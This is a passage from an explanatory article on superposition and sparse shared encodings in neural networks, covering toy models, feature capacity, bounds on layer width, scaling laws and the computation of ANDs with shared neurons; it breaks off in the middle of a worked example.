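# Sparse, shared encodings in neural networks: how a model works with few active channels, and what this means for locating and editing what it has learned

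## What are channels, features and sparse shared encodings?

A sparse shared encoding represents many properties of a neural network's input with a smaller set of numbers, each of which helps represent several properties. This works because any one input has only a few of these properties. For example, a French sonnet is very unlikely to also be a tax form, so the network can use some of the same numbers to represent either one. Sharing makes the network harder to interpret and edit, because a number that serves several properties has no single meaning, and changing it to edit one property disturbs the others.

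### The parts of a transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each token separately. It uses a nonlinear function to compute the activations of several thousand neurons from the residual stream, and adds their combined output back to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron's contribution as its activation times one fixed vector. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in its residual stream for each token, and 6,400 neurons per layer, or 307,200 neurons in total.

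A *channel* is one coordinate of a layer's activations, either a single neuron or one dimension of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains an important difference between the two using word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a model's input. If you multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse, the model computes the same function, although every coordinate now holds something else. The individual dimensions of the embedding space therefore have no special status, and much the same is true of the residual stream. Neurons do have a special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This gives training some reason to align features with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

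### Features and their directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define strictly. They considered three definitions and worked with the idea that a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

The usual model of how features sit in a layer is a weighted sum. Suppose there are d features and m channels. Let fᵢ be the strength of feature i on the current input, with zero meaning absent, and let wᵢ be a list of m numbers, the *feature direction*, which gives the pattern that feature i adds across the channels. The activations are then

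h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

The features can be complicated functions of the text, and only the step from features to activations is a plain sum. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work this way. The familiar evidence for it is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

The hypothesis is probably not entirely true. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an essay that accepts it for most purposes, cites an experiment on the image classifier InceptionV1 in which scaling up one layer's activations was enough to change the label from cougar to fire screen. A looser version of the hypothesis may be sufficient. A discussion in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread allows for features that need more than one direction, and describes this as a small change as long as the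 features still behave linearly.

### Three codes for six features

Take six features of a text: French, German, poetry, recipe, computer code, legal. How many channels do they need?

With one channel per feature the answer is six. Any combination of features is readable, and each channel has a plain meaning.

A dense code needs only three channels for the six features. Each feature gets a number from 1 to 6, written in binary with one digit per channel, so French is (0,0,1), German is (0,1,0) and poetry is (0,1,1). This works as long as exactly one feature is present. But activations add up, so a text with both French and German produces (0,1,1), which is the pattern for poetry.

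A sparse shared code lies between these. Use four channels and give each feature a different pair of them:

- French (1,1,0,0)
- poetry (1,0,1,0)
- recipe (1,0,0,1)
- computer code (0,1,1,0)
- German (0,1,0,1)
- legal (0,0,1,1)

Adding channels 1 and 2, subtracting 1, and replacing any negative result with zero gives the value of the feature "French". The result is 1 for a French text and 0 for a poem, because a poem turns on only one of the two channels. The same rule, applied to the appropriate pair of channels, reads every other feature without error, provided only one feature is present at a time.

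If the text is French poetry, the channels read (2,1,1,0). The rule correctly detects French and poetry, each at strength 2, but it also detects "recipe" and "computer code" at strength 1. This is *interference*, an error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions. A readout that looks for two features whose patterns add up to the channel values gets the right answer for 12 of the 15 possible pairs, including this one. No readout can tell the other three pairs apart, because French with legal, poetry with German, and recipe with computer code all give (1,1,1,1).

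*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide, illustrates the same idea with three neurons, where neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Three neurons hold only three concepts this way, but a hundred channels have 4,950 different pairs, each of which could represent a feature. An input with one feature would then activate only two channels. Each channel would still be part of 99 features, so deleting any channel would harm the model on some inputs.

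### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Every channel in the four-channel code responds to three unrelated things. A neuron like that is *polysemantic*. Neurons can be polysemantic even when the network has no more features than channels, as an example with two features shows.

If the French feature has the direction (1, 0) and the poetry feature has the direction (0, 1), each has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes French to (0.71, 0.71) and poetry to (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, so the inner product of the activations with the French direction gives the exact strength of French, however much poetry is present. The features are hard to distinguish by looking at one neuron at a time, but rotating the axes to match their directions separates them again.

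Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, therefore put the definition on the directions and leave the neurons out of it. A set of features is in *superposition* if

1. every feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set (their inner product is not zero), and
2. a single readout recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

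R² measures recovery. It is the share of a feature's variance that the readout accounts for, and it is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a readout that always outputs the average. The rotated pair fails condition 1. The four-channel code meets both conditions if texts with two features are rare enough. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than channels, and people usually use the word for this case.

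Rotation is one of several ways neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists others. Training may stop at a solution that is good but untidy, or two features that tend to occur together may share a neuron. The calculation itself may also require mixtures. For example, a small network can multiply x by y using the difference between the squares of x + y and x − y, and its neurons will look polysemantic to someone who expected one for x and one for y. The essay does not demonstrate such a case in a real model, and it accepts that superposition probably explains a good part of what people observe. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* comes closest to a real parallel. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the principal components of the activations (directions at right angles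 to each other that capture as much of the variation as possible) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than single neurons did. Principal components never outnumber the channels, so this improvement came from a change of axes alone.

### Four things called sparsity

The word "sparse" describes different things in this subject. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one kind of sparsity as evidence for another.

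| Kind | What there are few of | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature sparsity | features present in any one input | many features can share channels at little cost | how many channels are active |
| Activation sparsity | channels active on any one input | the output on this input depends on few channels | whether the network could do without any channel |
| Weight sparsity | nonzero connections, whatever the input | the whole network runs on few connections | how many behaviours each connection serves |
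| Sparsity of a behaviour | components needed for one behaviour | the behaviour has a findable location | whether those components do other work too |

Feature sparsity does not imply activation sparsity. If we randomly rotate a code that has one channel per feature, a single feature then activates practically every channel, even though the inputs are the same. We can infer little from activation sparsity about how large a network needs to be, as we saw with the hundred-channel code. A behaviour that needs only a handful of neurons may also share all of them with other behaviours, which makes it hard to edit that behaviour alone.

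Most of the evidence about channels, features and sparse shared encodings comes from ablation, probes and circuits. In *ablation*, researchers replace a component's activation with zero or its average to see what depends on that component. A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum of the channels, trained to predict a named property from the activations. A *circuit* is the set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers usually look for it by ablating the parts they think the behaviour doesn't need.

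What an ablation shows depends on how the researchers choose which components to switch off. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They chose the weakest activations afresh on each forward pass (each time the model ran). The result is evidence of activation sparsity, but it doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons could be removed permanently.

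A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. For example, no weighted sum of the channels in the four-channel code can read "French" exactly, even if every text has just one feature. The patterns for French and legal add up to the same total as those for poetry and German, so the readings of any weighted sum (with or without an added constant) must also have the same total for both pairs. Correct readings for "French" would total 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Setting negative readings to zero removes this problem. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that a claim about recovering a feature has to state the kind of readout.

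### Where the idea comes from

The idea of sparse encoding is older than deep learning. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses encode natural signals efficiently, with as few nerve impulses as the message allows. If so, we would expect only a few neurons to fire at a time. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a computer learn a set of small patterns from which it could rebuild patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. The learned patterns resembled those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics developed mainly in the 2000s, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Reading features from a narrow layer is the same problem, except that the directions are normally known in advance in compressed sensing and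 have to be estimated in a trained network.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had built on this earlier work. They added a direct demonstration, in small networks trained on artificial data, that training alone can produce superposition when features are sparse. They knew of no earlier unambiguous case, and said it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) have since combined the neuroscience, the mathematics and the interpretability research into one account, and they think there is ample evidence that networks use superposition.

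Cammarata disputes that superposition explains the polysemantic neurons that made it famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, he argues that he and his colleagues misread the classic examples. The best known is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour that cats and cars share, as IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He has also done a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can go positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main function. For GPT-2 XL, his figure is about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, compared with 1.7%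 interpretable in his own 2023 study.

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says, and on how many of the weaker activations one examines. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose classification depends on the definition. It is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it is plainly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases its output adds "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. When they judged neurons by their output, they found two unrelated concepts added at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they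 sampled.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition would remain. Each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream of 1,600 channels, where at most 1,600 vectors can be at right angles to one another. Many of the neurons' vectors may repeat each other, so 307,200 is not a count of features. But the more neurons have a clear, separate meaning, the more directions the residual stream has to hold.

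## How can a layer store more features than it has channels?

When a layer stores more features than it has channels, some of the features' directions must overlap and interfere with each other. Whether the extra features are worth the error this causes depends mainly on how often overlapping features occur in the same input and how the next layer reads them.

### Two features in one channel

Suppose that 5% of texts are recipes and 5% are legal texts, independently of each other, so that one text in 400 is both. Let f₁ be 1 for a recipe and 0 for anything else, and let f₂ do the same for legal texts. One channel can hold both features as a difference:

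h = f₁ − f₂.

The readout uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU(h) gives the value of "recipe" and ReLU(−h) gives the value of "legal". An ordinary recipe makes h equal to 1, so the readings are 1 and 0. A contract makes h equal to −1, so the readings are 0 and 1. A text that is neither makes h equal to 0, so both readings are 0. The readout fails only when a text is both, such as a court ruling that reprints a recipe, because h is again 0 and both features are missed.

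If each feature is present with probability p, this failure has probability p² and produces a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the expected error is 2p². Without sharing, the channel could serve recipes alone and the readout could always output "not legal", for an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, the shared channel has an error of 0.005 and the dedicated channel has 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing gives the smaller error whenever p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues, who use this example, add that the dedicated channel's error falls to p(1 − p), or 0.0475, if the readout outputs the average for the feature it dropped. Sharing then gives the smaller error only when p is below 1/3.

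The R² of each feature in the shared channel is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear readout (a weighted sum of the channels plus a constant) can't match this. The reading for "recipe" should be 0 at h = −1, 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = 1, but no straight line passes through all three points. The best line at p = 0.05 is 0.05 + 0.5h, which gives 0.55 for an ordinary recipe and −0.45 for a contract. Its R² is 0.5 however rare the features are. The total error over both features is 0.0475, the same as from dropping one feature and guessing its average. Shi and colleagues show more generally that if d uncorrelated features of equal variance go into m channels, the best linear readout leaves at least as much squared error as dropping d − m of them. By this measure, sharing channels is no better than dropping features unless a nonlinear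 step follows.

### Three features in two channels

Now take three features and two channels, and place the feature directions at 120 degrees to one another:

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two of the directions is −0.5. The readout takes the inner product of the activations with each direction and applies ReLU.

If only feature 1 is present, at strength t, the three inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so the readings are correct at any strength. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength t, the inner products are t/2, t/2 and −t. The readout identifies the right two features but gives each half its true strength. If one were less than half as strong as the other, the readout would miss the weaker one. A better readout could recover the true strengths, because every point in the plane lies on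 one of the three directions or between two neighbouring ones, and only one mixture of those two produces it. So if at most two features are present, the two channels determine all three strengths exactly.

If all three features are present at the same strength, their directions cancel and both channels read zero, just as they do when no feature is present, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. The same problem affects any set of strengths, because adding an equal amount to all three leaves the channels unchanged. The directions are already as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, so rearranging them wouldn't help. The code works only if inputs with all three features are rare enough to ignore.

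### Which features share after training?

Someone designed both of those codes by hand. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, training finds similar ones by itself. The input x is a list of feature strengths. Each strength is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer channels and then tries to rebuild it:

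h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The network uses the same directions for writing and for reading, and b is a list of constants called biases. The loss is the average over inputs of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A feature with low importance adds little to the loss if the network gets it wrong.

The main experiment used 20 features and five channels. Importance fell by 30% from each feature to the next, so the tenth mattered about 4% as much as the first. When every feature was present in every input, training gave the five most important features a direction each and dropped the other 15. A version of the network without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, features began to share directions as they became sparser. The less important ones did so first, initially in pairs of exact opposites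 like "recipe" and "legal" above. When features were sparser still, the most important ones also shared directions, and other shapes appeared. A network with 80 features and 20 channels appeared to give the same result on a larger scale.

We can see why by splitting the loss by how many features are present. When S is close to 1, almost every input has one feature or none. Inputs with none add to the loss only if some bias is positive. For inputs with one feature, a negative overlap adds no error, because ReLU removes it. A small positive overlap would add error, but a slightly negative bias cancels it. That bias also lowers the output for the feature that is present, and slightly longer directions in the trained networks compensated for this. The remaining error comes from inputs with several features, which are rare.

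Elhage and colleagues mapped the outcomes more carefully with two features and one channel. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varied how often both features occurred. They trained ten networks for each setting and discarded the worst. The results fall into three regions:

| How often features occur | Importance of the second feature | Outcome |
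|---|---|---|
| often | low | the first feature has the channel and the second is dropped |
| often | high | the second feature has the channel and the first is dropped |
| rarely | comparable to the first | the two share the channel as opposites |

Some of the changes between regions are abrupt. Calculating the loss separately for each of the three codes shows that, as the features become rarer, the loss of one code falls below that of another, and the best solution jumps. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found that other changes are gradual. He also found a fourth outcome, which the comparison of three codes had left out. When both features are common and important, both can have a weight of about 0.71 with the same sign, so the channel holds their sum.

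How a model arranges features depends on how often each occurs as well as on its importance. When five equally important features share two channels and each is present in 5% of inputs, their directions form a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues then changed how often one of the five occurred. When it occurred more often, the other four directions moved away from it. When it occurred less often, they moved closer, and below a certain frequency the model dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposites.

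Features in real text are rarely independent, and this affects which ones share channels. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm. Features that usually occurred together tended to end up at right angles if there was room, and close to each other if there wasn't. With even less room, the network stored one direction for the pair and lost the difference between them. A group of related features may therefore be almost free of interference among themselves, even in a network where many features share channels. A direction found in a trained network may also represent several properties that nearly always occur together.

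These hidden channels are like dimensions of the residual stream, because rotating them changes nothing. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a second ReLU on the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, many neurons then served one feature each, and more and more of them became polysemantic as the features became sparser. Both kinds could exist in the same network. This variant has a weakness: the task only requires copying the input, so the extra ReLU is just an obstacle, and training finds ways around it where it can. (Whether shared channels can also support computing something new is the subject of the next section.)

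At least five outside groups or individuals reproduced parts of this work, which is unusually good support for a result about toy networks. However, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the map of outcomes is quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues expected sharing and polysemantic neurons to carry over to large networks, but were much less sure that the geometric shapes would.

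### Feature capacity

It's useful to have a number for how much of a channel each feature gets. For a feature with direction wᵢ, the *feature capacity* is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ, ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is an inner product, and the sum runs over all features including i itself. If wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, only the term for i itself remains and Cᵢ is 1. Each overlap makes the bottom of the fraction larger and Cᵢ smaller. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of channels.

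In the channel that holds "recipe" and "legal", each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, for a total of 1. With three directions at 120 degrees, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, for a total of 2. Both totals are the maximum possible. In the previous section's code, which places six features on pairs of four channels, each feature overlaps with four others and has a capacity of 4/(4 + 4) = 1/2, for a total of 3 out of a possible 4. All the entries in this code are zero or positive, so the directions all point partly the same way and overlap more than they need to.

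Elhage and colleagues, who call the same quantity feature dimensionality, measured it in a network with 400 equal features and 30 channels. As they changed the sparsity, the capacities clustered at a few fractions:

- 3/4, for four directions that form a tetrahedron
- 2/3, for triangles
- 1/2, for pairs of opposites
- 2/5, for pentagons
- 3/8, for eight directions that form a twisted cube (a square antiprism).

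The average stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, because pairs of opposites are a very effective code. The shapes also lay at right angles to each other, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape. This makes several errors less likely to add up on the same reading.

Small capacities made the networks more vulnerable in a way that ordinary test inputs don't show. Elhage and colleagues tested the networks with small input changes chosen to do as much harm as possible, and found them more than three times as vulnerable once features began to share channels. The vulnerability closely followed the number of features per channel. Each overlap lets an attacker disturb the reading of an important feature through another feature.

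Scherlis and colleagues (2022) used capacity to work out when it helps for features to share dimensions. In a toy model with a quadratic nonlinearity, the answer depends on a feature's kurtosis, which measures how much of its variation comes from rare, large values. According to Shi and colleagues, some features get a fraction of a dimension when the kurtosis is above 3, and below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 when present, and is otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, where p is the probability that it is present. It therefore passes the threshold when p is below 1/3. The exact threshold is specific to this model and its loss.

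Capacity describes only how the feature directions are arranged. It doesn't measure how accurately a feature can be read out, and a feature with a large share of the capacity may still have no effect on what the network does.

### Sharing by accident

Neurons can also become polysemantic in networks with at least as many channels as features, and Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the random starting weights can lead several features to be represented by the same neuron. The features may never separate if training also includes noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations. Lecomte and colleagues established this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

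Some features could easily end up sharing a neuron by chance. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons would remain unused. These collisions have little to do with capacity, so adding neurons would make them rarer but would not rule them out.

If some sharing comes from the initialisation, changing the initialisation should reduce it. In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report that they gave a toy network enough neurons to avoid polysemantic ones, and changed its initialisation and training. Each neuron then represented one feature, with no apparent downside, at least in some limiting cases. To show that a layer in a real model has run out of room, one would therefore have to count more readable features than channels.

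### How far apart can the directions be?

Information capacity hardly limits how many features a layer can store. If each of 1,000 channels can take 201 distinguishable values, the layer holds about 7,650 bits, and naming which 10 of a million features are present takes only about 178 bits. With unlimited precision, a single channel could hold everything. Elhage and colleagues describe a code that packs two numbers into one by rounding the first and using the leftover digits for the second, though they think networks are unlikely to use such codes widely. When features are stored as directions, the limits come from overlap between those directions.

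How small can the overlaps be? Take d directions of length 1 in m channels, with d larger than m, and write all their inner products in a table with d rows and d columns. The entries on the diagonal are all 1, so they add up to d. This is also the sum of the table's eigenvalues, of which at most m are nonzero. If m numbers add up to d, their squares add up to at least d²/m, and for a table like this the squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of all the entries. Taking away the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m to spread over the d(d − 1) other entries. The largest overlap must therefore be at least

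√[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))].

The Welch bound, which dates from 1974, gives a minimum for the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 channels, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.03 or more. Adding more directions hardly raises this minimum, which levels off at 1/√m for m channels, or 0.032 here. Directions can reach the bound exactly only if all pairs overlap equally, which is impossible for more than m(m + 1)/2 directions, or 500,500 here.

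A layer can fit far more directions if we allow somewhat larger overlaps. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use a standard argument with random directions in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. In a layer with m channels, a coin toss sets each entry of each direction to +1/√m or −1/√m. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2). As long as this chance, multiplied by the number of pairs, stays below 1, some set of coin tosses must keep every overlap within μ. For 1,000 channels and overlaps of up to 0.2, this guarantees room for about 22,000 directions. Doubling the number of channels squares the guaranteed number of directions, so 2,000 channels have room for about 485 million.

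People usually have this fact in mind when they say that a network can store exponentially many features. But it concerns pairs of directions, and the activations are a sum of several. If ten features are present and each overlaps with an eleventh by 0.03, the reading for the eleventh could be off by 0.3 if all the errors have the same sign, or by about 0.1 if the signs are random. How wide the layer must be depends a great deal on which of these cases we plan for.

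### How wide must the layer be?

Suppose at most k of the d features are present in any input, with strengths between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues prove that a number of channels proportional to k² log d is enough for one fixed weighted sum per feature to read every feature to within a tolerance ε, whichever features are present. The proof follows from the random directions above. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, then k features together can't shift a reading by more than ε, and keeping overlaps that small takes a number of channels proportional to k² log d.

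The harder half is to show that no cleverer design avoids the k². One obvious idea is to read each feature along a different direction from the one used to write it. To read "French" cleanly, the reading direction has to be at nearly right angles to the directions in which the layer writes other features. The writing directions themselves may overlap heavily. Garg and colleagues even construct a code in which all the writing directions are nearly parallel and every feature is still readable. (This requires long vectors. If all writing and reading directions have lengths close to 1, they must nearly coincide for each feature, and different features must be nearly at right angles.)

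Their lower bound covers all such designs. It uses the table of inner products between reading and writing directions, in which the diagonal entries are close to 1 and the rank is at most m:

1. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a table of this kind can't have only small entries off the diagonal unless m is large.
2. If m is too small, every large enough group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
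3. A result from graph theory, Turán's theorem, then implies that some feature suffers interference of this size from at least 2k others.
4. At least k of these others shift the reading in the same direction, so an input with exactly those k features produces an error larger than ε.

The width must therefore grow at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(d/k), which is nearly the same as the upper bound. Garg and colleagues add that a bias and an activation function after the weighted sum don't change this much when the task is to decide whether a feature is present. This is consistent with the "recipe" example, because the ReLU there improved the estimate of the value, while the bound concerns how many features can be present at once. A cut-off at h = 0.5 would have sorted those texts correctly without the ReLU.

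Sparse optimisation does better than computing a fixed sum for each feature. It considers all lists of feature strengths that would produce the observed activations, and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest total. Results from compressed sensing show that this method recovers every combination of k features exactly with a width proportional to k log(d/k), provided the directions meet a condition that suitable random ones satisfy. Klindt and colleagues rely on guarantees of this kind when they claim that sparse coding can disentangle features in real networks, where the directions also have to be estimated. A later section covers that problem.

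The input in step 4 is very unlucky. Vompa (2026), in the single-author preprint *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers an ordinary input. With random directions and a given set of k features, the errors mostly cancel, so a width proportional to k log d is enough for a plain weighted sum to read all d features correctly with high probability. The k² is needed to cover every combination of features.

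The table compares the growth terms for a million features, ten of them present, using natural logarithms.

| Readout | Inputs covered | Growth term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| one weighted sum per feature (sufficient, Garg and colleagues) | every combination | k² log d | about 1,400 |
| one weighted sum per feature (necessary, Garg and colleagues) | every combination | (k²/log k)·log(d/k) | about 500 |
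| one weighted sum per feature (sufficient, Vompa) | a given combination, with high probability | k log d | about 140 |
| sparse optimisation (sufficient) | every combination | k log(d/k) | about 115 |

These values leave out constant factors, so they are not numbers of channels, but two of the proofs supply the constants. Suppose all ten features have strength 1, we accept errors of up to 0.5, which is just enough to tell present from absent, and we allow a 1% chance that the random directions fail. The argument from pairwise overlaps then requires about 26,000 channels to cover every combination. Vompa's formula requires about 1,530 to cover a given combination, slightly fewer than the 1,600 in GPT-2 XL's residual stream. Neither figure is the smallest possible.

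A weighted sum can succeed here even though linear readouts did so badly in the "recipe" example, because the two results measure different things. With ten features present and 1,600 channels, a typical reading is off by about 0.08. That is small next to a strength of 1, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates present features from absent ones. R², however, compares the squared error with the feature's own variance. Each feature is absent from nearly all inputs, so its variance is only about 0.00001, while an error of 0.08 on every input gives a squared error of about 0.006. Judged by R², the readout is useless until a nonlinear step, such as the cut-off, removes the small errors.

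Vompa thinks the guarantee that typically applies to networks is the one where each input only has to work with high probability. His simulations agree with the formula when failures are rare, but they choose both the directions and the features at random. Trained directions aren't random, and features in text come in clusters. "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions and even reinforce each other, as he points out, but then a text about Christmas in July is harder to read correctly. A single layer can't carry out sparse optimisation, because it only computes weighted sums and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement step-by-step methods of this kind over several layers, but the proof doesn't show that trained transformers do this.

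All these formulas also assume that k stays fixed as d grows, which is why they give exponential numbers. If every feature instead has the same probability p of being present, adding features also increases the number present in each input. Elhage and colleagues show that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of channels, with roughly 1/(p log(1/p)) features per channel. Ignoring constants, this is about 145 if each feature occurs in one input in a thousand, and about 8,700 if each occurs in one in 100,000. A layer could still hold far more features than it has channels, but only if most of them are very rare.

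### Does sharing explain why wider models do better?

Prediction loss falls along a fairly regular curve as language models get larger. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference is one of the main reasons. If many directions are spread evenly through m channels, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. If the loss comes mostly from these overlaps, it should be proportional to 1/m, so doubling the number of channels should halve it.

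They tested this in a version of the toy autoencoder with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled the amount of sharing through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights. With positive weight decay, the network stored the most common features with little sharing and dropped the rest. The loss was then roughly proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, and it followed a power law in the width only if the feature frequencies also followed a power law. With negative weight decay, which pushes the directions towards length 1, the network stored nearly all features with overlaps. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m for quite different frequency distributions, but faster for one in which frequency drops very steeply from common to rare features. At the same width, networks with more sharing had lower loss.

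Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which converts the final residual stream into a score for every token. The average squared overlap of these directions fell roughly as 1/m. For the loss they fitted the formula

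L = C/m^α + constant,

in which the constant stands for everything that doesn't depend on the model's size, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The exponent α came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models they inferred a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06.

This is close to the predicted value of 1, though the first estimate falls short of it by more than twice its stated margin. The match is weak evidence about the cause. The constant can vary with the model family and the test data, which makes a good fit easier to get. Wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the two contributions may be similar in size. The measured overlaps are also weak evidence, because random directions would have the same average squared overlap of 1/m.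 And tokens are at best a small part of what a model represents, so we can learn little from the output matrix about features in the middle layers.

The same exponent can have other causes. Liu and colleagues mention a model in which the loss falls as 1/width because many parts of the network do the same job and their independent errors average out. They think it applies mainly to networks that are large relative to their task. A more direct test would change the amount of interference in language models of the same width and depth, and check whether the loss changes as predicted. Liu and colleagues did the equivalent in their toy network. For language models, they point to nGPT, a design that keeps its vectors at length 1 and trains faster, but it wasn't built to isolate interference.

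## Can a network compute with shared channels, or only store features in them?

A network can compute with shared channels, but this takes far more width than storing the same number of features. When a layer only stores features, a later readout can filter out the interference. To compute a new feature, neurons have to apply a nonlinear function while the interference is still there. The weights also have to encode which old features each new feature is computed from, and a network has a limited number of them.

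A layer can store a feature well enough to read but not well enough to compute with. Suppose the reading for "French" is always above 0.5 when the feature is present and below 0.5 when it is absent, but sometimes only slightly. A cut-off at 0.5 then always reads the feature correctly. But Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that two features stored this way can have an AND (a feature that is present exactly when both are) that no cut-off can read, even after another layer of neurons. Their constructions therefore keep every reading within a small tolerance of 0 or 1.

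### All pairs from a few neurons

One neuron can compute "French poetry" as ReLU(French + poetry − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Doing this for every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues need far fewer, because their neurons don't belong to particular pairs:

1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are present.
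2. The readout for a pair averages all the neurons that read both members of the pair.

A case with seven features and seven neurons is small enough to work through by hand. The subsets here are chosen instead of random, so that any two features have exactly two neurons in common:

| Neuron | Features it reads |
|---|---|
| A | French, poetry, legal, computer code |
| B | French, poetry, recipe, satire |
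| C | French, German, legal, satire |
| D | French, German, recipe, computer code |
| E | poetry, German, recipe, legal |
| F | poetry, German, computer code, satire |
| G | recipe, legal, computer code, satire |

A French poem gives neurons A and B a value of 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves the others at 0. The readout for "French poetry" averages A and B and gives 1, which is correct. The readout for "legal and computer code" averages A and G and gives 1/2, although the poem is neither. This false firing happens because neuron A, which responded to French and poetry, also belongs to the other pair. Ten of the 21 pairs get a false reading of 1/2, and the remaining ten read 0. A cut-off at 3/4 removes these errors, and seven neurons can then compute all 21 ANDs for any text with at most two of the features, because no two pairs share both neurons.

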